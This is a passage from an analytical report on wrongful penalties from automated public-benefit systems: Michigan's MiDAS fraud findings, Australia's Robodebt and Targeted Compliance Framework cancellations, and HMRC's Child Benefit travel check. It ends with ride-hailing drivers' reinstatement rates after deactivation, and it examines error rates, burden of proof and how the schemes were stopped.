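4. It sent notices that ended any current benefits and demanded repayment, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpaid amount.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days and didn't pay, it intercepted her tax refunds. If they didn't cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

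Intent distinguishes fraud from a mistake, and the software could not assess it. One question for claimants was why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. A lawyer for some of them told Bridge Magazine that anyone who ticked "I needed the money" automatically got a fraud finding.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Her former employer said she had quit, which would have made her ineligible. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, and she didn't respond. A year later it demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting some of the agency's emails without reading them, but she had little reason to expect anything important from an agency that no longer paid her.

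Many other cases began with "income spreading". If an employer reported only a worker's total pay for the quarter, the software divided it evenly over 13 weeks. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407 before a layoff and nothing for the rest of the quarter. According to a lawsuit, the software spread his pay over the whole quarter. That comes to about $724 a week, including weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits. The state seized his tax refund of about $8,500 and later returned it.

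### What the 93% error rate measures

The agency first rechecked its findings in 2016, with the federal Department of Labor. The system had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. The state had reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Even if every unreviewed finding was correct, 39% of all flagged cases were wrong.

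The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives an interim count, and its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures, which exclude cases that claimants had appealed.

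| Review | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 2016: computer decided alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim: some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final: computer decided | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final: referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| August 2017, final: all unappealed findings | 62,784 | 70% |

"Some staff involvement" could mean very little, so human involvement may not be the reason the error rate was half as high. The district court found that when employees decided a case, they applied the same rules as the software, so they still treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. In Khadija Cole's two cases, employees opened both files, but the computer took each from "pending adjudication" to "issue closed" within seconds.

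The agency also didn't choose at random which cases went to investigators. It may have sent them the more suspicious ones, which would lower the reversal rate even if the investigators added nothing. The categories seem to have shifted, since the agency counted about 28,000 cases with staff involvement in May but 22,589 in August. The final comparison of 85% with 44% is better than the interim one because it covers every unappealed case. It still doesn't measure how many mistakes the staff prevented, but investigators who were wrong 44% of the time were a poor safeguard.

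Claimants could also still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, people in most reversed cases had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. In the interim count, 72% of reversals involved averaged wages. The agency dropped those findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, so some of these claimants may have been working while they claimed. The fraud penalties were still wrongful because the agency lacked adequate evidence of fraud, but it might often have been fair to demand only the overpaid benefits.

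### How many people Michigan wrongly accused

Published totals vary because some count cases and others count people. The common figure of 20,000 is based on counting each of the 20,965 cases reversed in the first review as one person. The figure of 40,000 is the number of people whose cases were under review in early 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), so it includes people whose findings the agency later confirmed.

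The final review allows a better estimate of how many people were wrongly accused. It covered 49,910 people and overturned 43,928 fraud findings, according to MIRS's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Another 18,856 findings stood, so even if each belonged to a different person, at least 31,054 people had a finding reversed. The maximum is 43,928, if each reversal involved a different person. The agency therefore wrongly accused between 31,000 and 44,000 people, not counting those who had already won an appeal.

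### Nine years of repair

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 but kept collecting the debts. FOX 17 (2017) reports that a federal judge ordered it to stop collecting in January 2017. A settlement the next month confirmed that the agency would review the old cases. It also ended income spreading and required notice and a chance to respond before any collection. By August the agency was refunding $20.8 million.

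A separate class action sought damages for harms that a refund doesn't cover, such as bankruptcy and eviction. Its lead plaintiff, Grant Bauserman, had protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway, then declared its own finding void three months later, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). The court ruled that people could claim damages from the state for violations of their right to due process. But in 2019 it had limited the class to people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015, so someone whose wages the agency began taking in 2014 got nothing from this case, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*.

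Michigan agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (MIRS, 2024) reports that 3,206 of 8,205 eligible people filed claims. After legal fees and other costs, $13.2 million remained, or about $4,100 per claimant. The judge called this "a 100 percent settlement or better" for the people the lawyers could represent. They were at most about a tenth of those the agency had wrongly accused.

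Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100% of the overpayment. But Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, wrote in *Automated Stategraft* in 2024 that the agency was still taking money from some people who had missed the 30-day deadline, including people who never received the decision.

### Australia's averaging error

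Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 and was separate from the software that has cancelled Australian job seekers' payments. Robodebt took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period, and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

Suppose Mia earns A$2,600 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job. She claims benefits for the other sixteen fortnights of the year and correctly reports that she has no income. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden A$16,000 of earnings while on benefits.

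If the full benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, a fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over sixteen fortnights, Mia appears to owe A$7,200, although she was entitled to every payment. Averaging also understates her income in the ten fortnights when she worked, but this doesn't reduce the apparent debt because she claimed nothing then.

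The method gives the right answer for someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight, but it makes mistakes for people with irregular work, such as casual and seasonal workers. These people are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). According to a summary by APRA (2024), a financial regulator, the commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

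The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) has the best figures on Robodebt's scale. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims but doesn't define "victim".

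These totals don't provide an error rate like Michigan's. The debts were unlawful because of how the government calculated them, but some of the people may still have been overpaid. In 2020 the government zeroed every debt based on averaging, so nobody had to work out what each person owed.

Compensation has taken even longer than in Michigan. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered new evidence supporting a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because a person pursued under the scheme had died.

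About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They can choose a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, or an individual assessment. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that payments after an individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, almost thirteen years after Robodebt started.

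### Making people prove their innocence

An agency that accuses someone of fraud normally has to prove it. Both systems reversed this burden of proof by producing an estimate, leaving the person to disprove it, and treating a lack of response as confirmation.

| | Michigan | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| What the person had to disprove | Intentional fraud | A debt |
| What the first request involved | Questions that did not give the reason for suspicion | A demand to explain a gap in reported income |
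| Result of not answering | Repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount | Repayment of the estimated debt |
| Time in operation | 22 months | About 4 years and 4 months |

Silence is evidence of guilt only if guilty people are more likely than innocent people to stay silent. Suppose an agency sends letters questioning 1,000 people, 100 of whom committed fraud, and half of the guilty and half of the innocent never see the letter. If everyone else replies and the agency treats silence as guilt, it finds 500 people guilty, 450 of whom are innocent. The fraud rate among the silent people is 10%, the same as among everyone questioned, so silence is not evidence of fraud in this case.

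Many people in Michigan had an innocent reason for not answering. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports that MiDAS searched claims going back six years before its launch, and by then claimants had moved or stopped checking their accounts. In Australia, disability, disadvantage or distress prevented some people from responding, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

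Agencies need some way to close a case when people ignore their letters. They could try to contact the person again, or provisionally demand the overpaid amount. But an unanswered letter can't show what someone intended when she filled in a form several years earlier.

Even people who opened Michigan's questionnaire could struggle to answer it. The form mentioned "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" without explaining why the agency was suspicious, and it didn't warn that failing to respond would lead to a fraud finding. An older version had included facts about the allegation, but the agency removed them even though a consulting firm, CSG, had advised it to make the form clearer. In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the district court found the notice inadequate and observed that adding a basic reason would have been little burden.

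A federal appeals court took a narrower view in 2023, granting two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly made such procedures unlawful, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. It didn't decide whether the questionnaires were constitutional. The four remaining plaintiffs had been sent notices and could have appealed through several levels before the state took any money. The court gave a lot of weight to these formal appeal rights, although some of the plaintiffs said the notices had gone to their old addresses.

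### Money from wrongful penalties

In theory, operators should impose fewer wrongful penalties if they have to pay for them, but Michigan's agency had the opposite incentive. Its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, MIRS reports. The Detroit Free Press' *Lawyer to judge* (2017) reports that the state planned to take $10 million from an agency fund in 2017 to balance its budget.

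An operator that keeps the penalties it collects gains even from penalising people who are almost certainly innocent. This doesn't prove that officials tolerated mistakes for the revenue. The agency also believed it was recovering money lost to fraud. CSG had urged it to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though that reluctance may have been one of the few protections claimants had.

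Australia's Robodebt scheme added no fourfold penalty but still collected A$751 million. It lost money in the end, because it has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily. Most of that cost came years later, so it would have done little to discourage the ministers and officials running the scheme in 2016.

### Why successful appeals did not stop the systems

Claimants who appealed in Michigan usually won. A state audit found that judges confirmed fraud in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But appeals resolved only 4,955 cases from the MiDAS period, about 7% of the total. Nobody appealed the other 62,784, so those findings would have remained in place even if every appeal had succeeded.

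Officials could have dismissed the 8% figure by arguing that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. They could also have tested that explanation by rechecking a random sample of 100 unappealed findings. The later review reversed 70% of such findings, so the sample would probably have contained between 60 and 80 mistakes.

The judges' decisions identified what was wrong. In April 2014 one judge blamed a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system" for a fraud finding against a landscaping worker, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The man had correctly reported quitting his job, but the system had apparently failed to import the record. Another judge found that MiDAS could not read faxed documents after staff scanned them into a separate database. Each ruling cancelled one penalty, but the fault kept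 producing others for more than a year, as Citron's theory would predict.

Some managers tried to silence the warnings by complaining repeatedly about critical judges to a senior official in the hearing system, who put pressure on the judges, according to the Detroit Free Press' *Judges feel pressured after blasting Michigan jobless agency* (2017). One judge said the agency had put him on a "hit list" and that he was then banned from hearing fraud cases. Appeals are not very independent if the agency can influence which judges hear them.

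Winning before a judge didn't always settle a claimant's case. Jason Doss, a car worker, told Bridge Magazine that he had already won a case before a judge over his right to some old benefits. MiDAS later classified what appear to be the same payments as fraud, and the agency took more than $14,000 from his wages.

In Australia, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous decisions, and the government also had legal advice that the method was unlawful. The Federal Court found that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, but the scheme continued for another two and a half years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing first-level tribunal decisions with important legal conclusions and creating a system to bring them to the attention of senior officials. This suggests that the scheme continued partly because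 the decisions against it were not widely known. Without publication, people contesting a debt might never learn that others had won with the same argument.

Pressure on the whole system worked better than individual appeals. Michigan's agency director testified that she switched off automatic fraud findings after staff warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. By then the agency also faced critical press coverage and a federal lawsuit. Australia's Robodebt ended after the Federal Court ruled in late 2019 that it was unlawful. That ruling was much harder to ignore than an individual appeal because it applied to the method and not just to one person's debt.

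The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. This would address a weakness in its other proposals, since publishing rulings helps only when officials are unaware of a fault or expect others to hold them to account. Michigan's managers knew what the judges were writing and complained about the judges. An auditor could have sampled unappealed cases itself, but it would also have needed the power to suspend the system to stop the penalties.

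## Benefit payments stopped by software in the UK and Australia

In 2025 the UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped a faulty benefits check within three months of launching it, reacting faster than the agencies behind MiDAS and Robodebt. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), by Britain's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, describes three versions of this check with different safeguards. Australia's penalties for job seekers were unlawful for more than two years before the government paused them.

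### Three versions of a travel check

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, and claimants generally have to live in the UK. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so payments can continue for years after a family has moved abroad. To find these families, the Home Office compared lists of claimants with airline passenger data and reported anyone who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks.

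Airlines collect these data before a flight, so a parent who cancels a holiday can appear to have left the country. A parent who flies out and returns by ferry can appear never to have come back. The Home Office warned HMRC that the data could not establish where someone lived and were only a starting point for enquiries.

In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff searched payroll tax records for signs of a UK job before contacting anyone. If they found none, HMRC suspended the payments immediately and wrote to the claimant asking for proof of residence.

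HMRC used temporary staff for the wider rollout in August 2025 because the experienced staff were not available in time. It decided that the tax check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the process, so parents working in the UK could lose their payments before anyone looked at their tax records. For trips to most European countries, HMRC also sent people an untested 14-page letter with over 70 questions. The travel search now covered five years instead of 12 months, a change that HMRC had not planned and noticed only after the launch.

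| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, August 2025 | Second rollout, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax check before contact | Yes | No | Yes |
| When payments stop | With the first letter | With the first letter | After a month without a reply |
| Travel data | Flights | Flights | Flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| People suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 | Not published |
| Share of them found ineligible | 61% | 38% | Not published |

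HMRC says that staff made every suspension and that it did not use automated decision-making. If so, the software only recommended penalties. But temporary staff who had not checked the tax records had little evidence besides the travel match, and HMRC opened 5,240 enquiries in the busiest week.

### How many suspensions were wrong

By April 2026 HMRC had cleared 14,156 (59%) of the 23,794 people whose payments it suspended in the first rollout. It confirmed 8,829 of them as eligible through its enquiries, often by telephone, and cleared the other 5,327 when it finally checked their tax records. Of the 23,794, it found 38% ineligible and left 3% unresolved.

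Other figures count only one of these groups. HMRC reported that by mid-November 2025 it had automatically reinstated payments to about 40% of eligible claimants. These were the 5,327 people with tax records, who make up 38% of the 14,156 but only 22% of everyone whose payments were suspended. Most of the other eligible claimants had to prove their eligibility before HMRC reinstated their payments. A National Audit Office summary says "over 8000" eligible claimants lost payments, which appears to leave out the people HMRC cleared through tax records. The full 14,156 is a better count of the people whose payments HMRC suspended before clearing them.

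The precision of the first rollout was therefore about 38%, or 41% if every unresolved case turns out to be ineligible. Both figures could be too high or too low. HMRC used a simplified tax check and accepted people's word over the phone, so it may have cleared some families who had left. It also ended payments to people who never replied, so some families counted as ineligible may still have been living in the UK.

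### What each safeguard could do

The value of the tax check is the easiest to estimate, because HMRC later ran it on the same people. If HMRC had run it first, 5,327 people would have kept their payments, and 51% of the resolved suspensions would have been correct instead of 39%. The figure in the pilot was 61%, so dropping the check explains about half of the decline, assuming that the simplified version cleared the right people.

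The five-year search may explain some of the rest, because it brought in old absences, including some from before the child was born. HMRC's explanation is that letting people confirm their eligibility by phone made it easier to pass. That could mean the rollout cleared people who should have failed, or that the pilot failed people who lived in the UK but couldn't gather the documents.

Even with the tax check, 39% of the suspensions in the pilot affected people HMRC later confirmed were eligible. Payroll records are independent of airline data, as a second check should be, but they don't cover parents who are self-employed or stay at home. These families need a chance to respond before they lose money, and HMRC gave them one only in the second rollout.

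HMRC had treated the pilot's high share of ineligible claims as a reason to suspend payments before questioning claimants. This order saved little money. At 2026–27 rates, Child Benefit for one child is about £117 a month, so paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would have cost about £1.1 million if each had one child. HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. It could also have tried to recover the extra month's payment from anyone it found ineligible.

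The second rollout started with 50 new cases a week, and HMRC raised this to 100 in April 2026. It also removed several groups who were likely to be eligible, shortened the forms and let people submit evidence online. The National Audit Office published no figures on how many of these cases were correct. HMRC first excluded all claimants in Northern Ireland, many of whom fly home through Dublin and cross a land border where nobody records them. It then readmitted those travelling to places other than Ireland, after finding that they broke the rules about as often as claimants elsewhere in the UK.

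Even if the new version is more accurate, the comparison won't show which change was responsible, because HMRC made so many at once. HMRC could test a single change by applying it at random, for example by giving half of the flagged families two weeks to reply and the other half a month.

### What the savings leave out

HMRC used the pilot to estimate that the scheme and some smaller checks would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million, or about £14 for every £1 spent. The travel check accounted for £366 million of the projected savings. The first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected in the first year, mainly because HMRC completed fewer enquiries than planned.

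The £60 million is about £6,300 for each of the roughly 9,500 claims that HMRC expected to be ineligible. That is more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate depends heavily on how long these claims had lasted or would have continued. By June 2026 HMRC had not updated the 14:1 figure to include the cost of correcting its mistakes, such as handling more than 22,500 calls.

A return calculated from the government's costs also leaves out what families lost when their payments were wrongly suspended. HMRC backdated the payments, but by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation, to 51 people. When asked about claimants' experience, HMRC pointed to the low level of compensation and complaints. But people had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and many may have decided that an average of £63 wasn't worth the effort.

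### A discretion missing from the software

HMRC removed a safeguard from a working process. Australia's Parliament added a safeguard to the law, but the government did not include it in the software.

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss compulsory activities such as appointments and job searches. Employment services, most of them outside contractors, record demerits. After five demerits, Services Australia, the benefits agency, assesses whether the job seeker is capable of meeting the requirements. Those who are enter the "penalty zone", where one more failure costs them a week's payment and a second costs two weeks'. A third failure cancels the payment, and they have to reapply and go without payment for four weeks.

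Before April 2022, the law required officials to impose the penalty if a job seeker had persistently failed to meet requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law, so officials had to decide whether the penalty was appropriate as well as whether the person had an excuse. For example, if someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up that afternoon, an official could decide that losing four weeks' income was too harsh.

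The software stayed the same and still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no excuse. The official had considered the excuse but had no opportunity to decide whether to cancel the payment, a decision that the law required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) therefore found these cancellations unlawful.

The cancellations affected 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. Some lost payments more than once, so there were 985 cancellations. Information Age reported 1,009 people because it added 45 who lost payments after the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had paused the first kind of cancellation. Those 45 fell under a separate rule for people who fail to get back in touch with their employment service within four weeks. DEWR did not pause that rule until September 2024. Because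 those 45 cases involved a different problem, 964 is the right figure for the number of people affected by the missing discretion.

### Why nobody updated the code

DEWR's policy staff assumed its lawyers knew the cancellations were automatic, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". Both groups thought the amendments would bring the law closer to existing practice, so neither expected the practice to change.

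Services Australia nearly found the problem in April 2021, a year before the law took effect, when it asked DEWR about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. After the meeting, DEWR wrote that it did not intend to change any processes and understood that Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised no further concerns.

Quality checks also missed the gap. DEWR tested whether the software followed its business rules, but those rules were out of date, so software that followed them would still break the law. Services Australia checked whether legislation supported individual decisions, but it too assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful. Testing the software only after code changes would also have missed the gap, because the change was in the law.

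Outside lawyers first raised the problem in September 2023, while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. Until then, job seekers bore the risk that their payments were being cancelled unlawfully. At the average rate of about 36 a month, DEWR would have cancelled about 350 more payments in the ten months after the first warning. The Ombudsman accepted that it was unclear whether DEWR should have stopped in September, but said DEWR knew enough to act once it had the draft advice.

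The same 2022 law required the head of DEWR to create a digital protections framework for job seekers, to set binding rules on matters such as fair procedure, transparency, bias and privacy. DEWR drafted one but put it aside after the Robodebt inquiry reported in 2023, saying it wanted to wait for rules covering the whole government. The Ombudsman replied that DEWR could have adopted a framework and revised it later. The protections still weren't in place more than three years after Parliament required them.

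### Unlawful cancellations and wrongful ones

All 985 cancellations were unlawful, but some of the job seekers might have lost their payments even if an official had used the discretion properly. DEWR therefore reviewed each case and offered immediate compensation only where it thought the cancellation had caused a loss. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for persistent mutual obligation failures*, it repaid people if the original decision had overlooked relevant information in the records, and it asked the others for more evidence.

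By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people, or 68%. It had paid 604 of them an average of about A$1,445, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The 68% is the closest figure to a reversal rate for all these penalties, because DEWR reviewed every case. But DEWR was judging its own mistakes from old files, which the Ombudsman found often contained little about job seekers' circumstances.

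The Ombudsman's second report called the compensation process unfair. People DEWR turned down had to find evidence about their lives up to three years earlier, although the error was the government's. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees had to make a separate claim. DEWR's first letter did not explain when or why the cancellation had happened, and its final letter did not say how much the person would get.

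The people affected were often poorly equipped to do this work. Nearly a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those who lost payments, compared with 16% of people using the employment service.

Many weaker cases had dropped out before cancellation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 suspected failures in the penalty zone and overturned 27% after speaking to the job seeker, most commonly because of illness or confusion about the requirement. In a separate three-month sample, it found that 51% of the people it assessed could not meet their requirements. The most common reason for this finding was that the person disclosed something new. Talking to people before imposing a penalty therefore prevented many mistakes, although it worked best for those who could explain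 their problems to a stranger.

Under the framework, payments in the penalty zone could stop automatically after a suspected failure, before the job seeker had a chance to explain. The Ombudsman recommended first giving job seekers five days to reconnect or give a reason. HMRC made the same change to Child Benefit, with a longer deadline.

### Restarting the penalties

DEWR found more faults once it began looking. When applying the four-week rule, the software had counted from the wrong notice and cancelled payments two days early. The consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system in June 2025 and could not give assurance that its decisions were sound. By then DEWR had also paused payment reductions and cancellations for people who had left a job or lost one through misconduct.

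Suspensions for missed activities were not paused. In August 2025 the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) said that hundreds of thousands of people were still having payments suspended each quarter. Job seekers whose payments are suspended can get back pay if they meet the requirement, but it may arrive too late to pay rent on time.

In August 2026 the department's head, Duggan, set out a staged return of penalties in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*. Cancellations under the four-week rule and suspensions for refusing suitable work would resume on 26 October if testing succeeded. Cancellations previously decided without human discretion would stay paused until early 2027, while DEWR arranged for people to take part in the decisions. DEWR's *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) had promised that officials would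 consider matters such as domestic violence and the risk of homelessness before reducing or cancelling a payment.

The two penalties resumed on schedule. They are much more common than the cancellations in the Ombudsman's first report. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) says in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that the same rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in a single year before the pause. The centre and four other groups objected that DEWR had not shown the system was lawful. The digital protections framework was also still missing, though DEWR had consulted on a draft in September and was considering the responses.

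One of those groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments cancelled illegally. That roughly matches 80,000 cancellations a year from December 2020, when the counting error began, to the pause in September 2024. If the estimate consists mainly of these cases, it is a poor measure of how many people suffered a loss. Someone who had already found a job may not have noticed that her payment ended two days early, while another person, given those two days, might have reconnected on the last one and kept her income.

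This larger group can now claim compensation somewhat more easily. According to DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework*, a written statement is usually enough to claim lost benefits, and claims for up to A$250 in other losses need little evidence. DEWR began inviting people to apply in October 2026, but they still have to make a claim even though the mistake was in the government's software.

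### Who stopped the penalties

HMRC stopped its own scheme under pressure from claimants, whose calls rose from 132 in the week of 15 September 2025 to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. Press reports and questions from Parliament's Treasury Committee followed from mid-October. Formal complaints about Child Benefit checks did not increase, so an agency watching only complaints would have missed the warning. HMRC had already recognised that something was wrong when it opened its largest weekly batch of enquiries, in the week of 20 October. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

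An official board had approved the rollout in advance, but it didn't know that HMRC staff had decided in May 2025 to drop the tax check. In June HMRC asked the board to approve a wider rollout based on the pilot's results but did not mention the change. The board's job was to oversee data sharing, and HMRC considered the check an internal matter. The board now asks agencies each year whether they have changed their processes.

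In Australia, the failure to exercise discretion came to light only because lawyers read the law, not through appeals or the press. The error was harder for claimants to spot than the one in the UK, where a parent in Belfast can say at once that she lives in the country. A job seeker who has missed an appointment can argue about her excuse, but she is unlikely to know that an official should also have considered whether to cancel her payment. Services Australia's standard letter gave no detailed reasons that might have told her.

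DEWR then paused the cancellations without a public announcement and took almost five months to tell the Ombudsman. SBS reported on the cancellations after DEWR published data in November 2024. As late as February 2025, Services Australia sent a job seeker a letter threatening the kind of cancellation that DEWR had paused.

The National Audit Office and the Ombudsman both reported after the agencies had stopped the penalties. The National Audit Office found how many suspensions were wrong and how the tax check had disappeared. The Ombudsman found that the cancellations were unlawful and recommended that DEWR revive its draft digital protections, which it did. Neither the National Audit Office nor the Ombudsman could order an agency to stop a penalty, so a faulty scheme could have continued while they investigated.

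## Reinstatement records from ride-hailing platforms

The National Audit Office could work out how many of HMRC's suspensions were wrong because HMRC reviewed nearly all of them. For ride-hailing drivers, the closest equivalent is a few reinstatement rates from American cities, which range from under 4% to 90%.

The reinstatement rates differ so much mainly because each describes a different group of drivers. The lowest comes from Chicago city data and covers every driver the platforms removed, according to Walk-Morris's *Rideshare Drivers Want a Fair Hearing Before Losing Their Jobs* (2026). A University of Washington study of Seattle, *Deactivation with and without Representation* (Schwartz, Weber and Brown, 2023), found a rate of about 80% among drivers helped by a union. The news site Documented reports two rates for New York, one from a drivers' guild and one from a survey.

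| City | Share reinstated | Denominator | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Under 4% | More than 30,000 drivers removed from the platforms | City data |
| New York | About 5% | 154 surveyed Uber drivers who had appealed | Civil rights group, using a drivers' union's survey |
| Seattle | About 80% | Drivers who got help from Drivers Union | University researchers |
| New York | 90% | Cases opened through the Independent Drivers Guild's process in 2024 | The guild |

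### How the rates fit together

The Chicago and Seattle rates could both be right even if drivers who sought help had the same chance of success in each city. Suppose the platforms remove 30,000 drivers, 1,500 of them seek help, and 1,200 of those get their accounts back. The reinstatement rate is 80% among drivers who sought help, but 4% among all drivers removed. Chicago's low rate could therefore mean that most removals were justified, that appeals worked badly, or that few drivers appealed.

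The two New York rates are also compatible. The guild says its process returned more than 4,000 drivers to work in 2024, or 90% of the cases opened, which implies about 440 unsuccessful cases that year. In the survey, about 146 of the 154 appellants were still locked out, so the guild's unsuccessful cases from 2024 alone could account for all of them. Some had contacted Uber directly instead of using the guild's process, and one driver at a hearing on the survey said he had been trying to get his account back since 2018.

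Both groups had a stake in the result. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected the survey responses while campaigning for a law to restrict deactivations, and drivers who were still locked out had the most reason to respond. The guild, which Uber partly funds, opposed the same law because it feared for its own appeals process. That process excludes drivers accused of crimes such as theft or assault while on the app, so the 90% figure leaves out some of the most difficult cases.

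The guild also says that every driver whose case went to arbitration returned to work. This could mean that the arbitrators found many mistakes, or that the guild took only its strongest cases to arbitration.

### What the Seattle study found

Seattle's rate is the most informative of the four because the researchers also recorded why drivers lost their accounts. In 2021 the city set up a centre, run by Drivers Union, to help Uber and Lyft drivers challenge deactivations. The researchers reviewed 1,420 cases the centre handled before it closed in January 2023. *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* (Yoon-Hendricks, 2023) reports that the union helped the researchers contact drivers but did not pay for the study.

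More than half of the cases involved minor problems, such as an expired for-hire licence, a scanned document where the company wanted the original, or a false result from an automated background check. The reinstatement rate is not an error rate, because it counts drivers who were rightly blocked over an expired licence and restored once they renewed it, as well as drivers who were wrongly blocked because a background check confused them with someone else.

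About 44% of the deactivations concerned the safety of passengers or vehicles. If the 80% reinstatement rate covers the same cases, more than half of these drivers must have returned to the app. Even if every driver in the other 56% was reinstated, the remaining 24% of the total would have to come from the safety cases. Some of these drivers may have been innocent, and others may have repaired a faulty car, but some dangerous drivers may also have returned.

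Lyft called the study's methodology flawed because it left out the other ways drivers could ask for a review. If company reviews restored many accounts quickly, the centre would have seen only the drivers whose accounts those reviews hadn't restored. But paperwork problems should be the easiest for company reviews to correct, and they made up a large share of the centre's work. Schwartz and colleagues heard that drivers often got little help from company support lines, particularly if they weren't fluent in English.

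The drivers who returned had been locked out for a median of 111 days. Anwar Abdella waited much longer. He said he stopped late one night in September 2022 because a drunk passenger was vomiting, and that she and her friend then attacked him. The police found he was not at fault, but Uber had already closed his account. Uber responded the following March, after he got help from the centre. It reactivated his account in August, but he couldn't drive until it had processed his updated documents.

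Schwartz and colleagues also found that drivers of colour and white drivers lost their accounts at similar rates, but drivers of colour got them back more often. The researchers concluded that companies were deactivating drivers of colour more often for problems that could be resolved. If a company required equally strong evidence against everyone, both groups should have similar success on appeal. But drivers of colour may have had more paperwork problems, or gained more from union staff who spoke their language. Comparing drivers who faced the same accusation would be a better test of bias.

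The 80% figure also doesn't measure how much the union's help improved a driver's chances. Drivers with strong cases may have been more likely to seek help, and some would have won on their own. A centre with more requests than it can handle could choose cases by lottery and compare the results with those of the drivers it turned away.

### How many drivers the companies remove

Uber told Documented that it permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in the first half of 2025, mostly for fraud or safety incidents. Uber also calls permanent deactivations "rare" in its lawsuit against the city, quoted in Straight Arrow's *Ride-share rivals unite to fight new law protecting drivers*.

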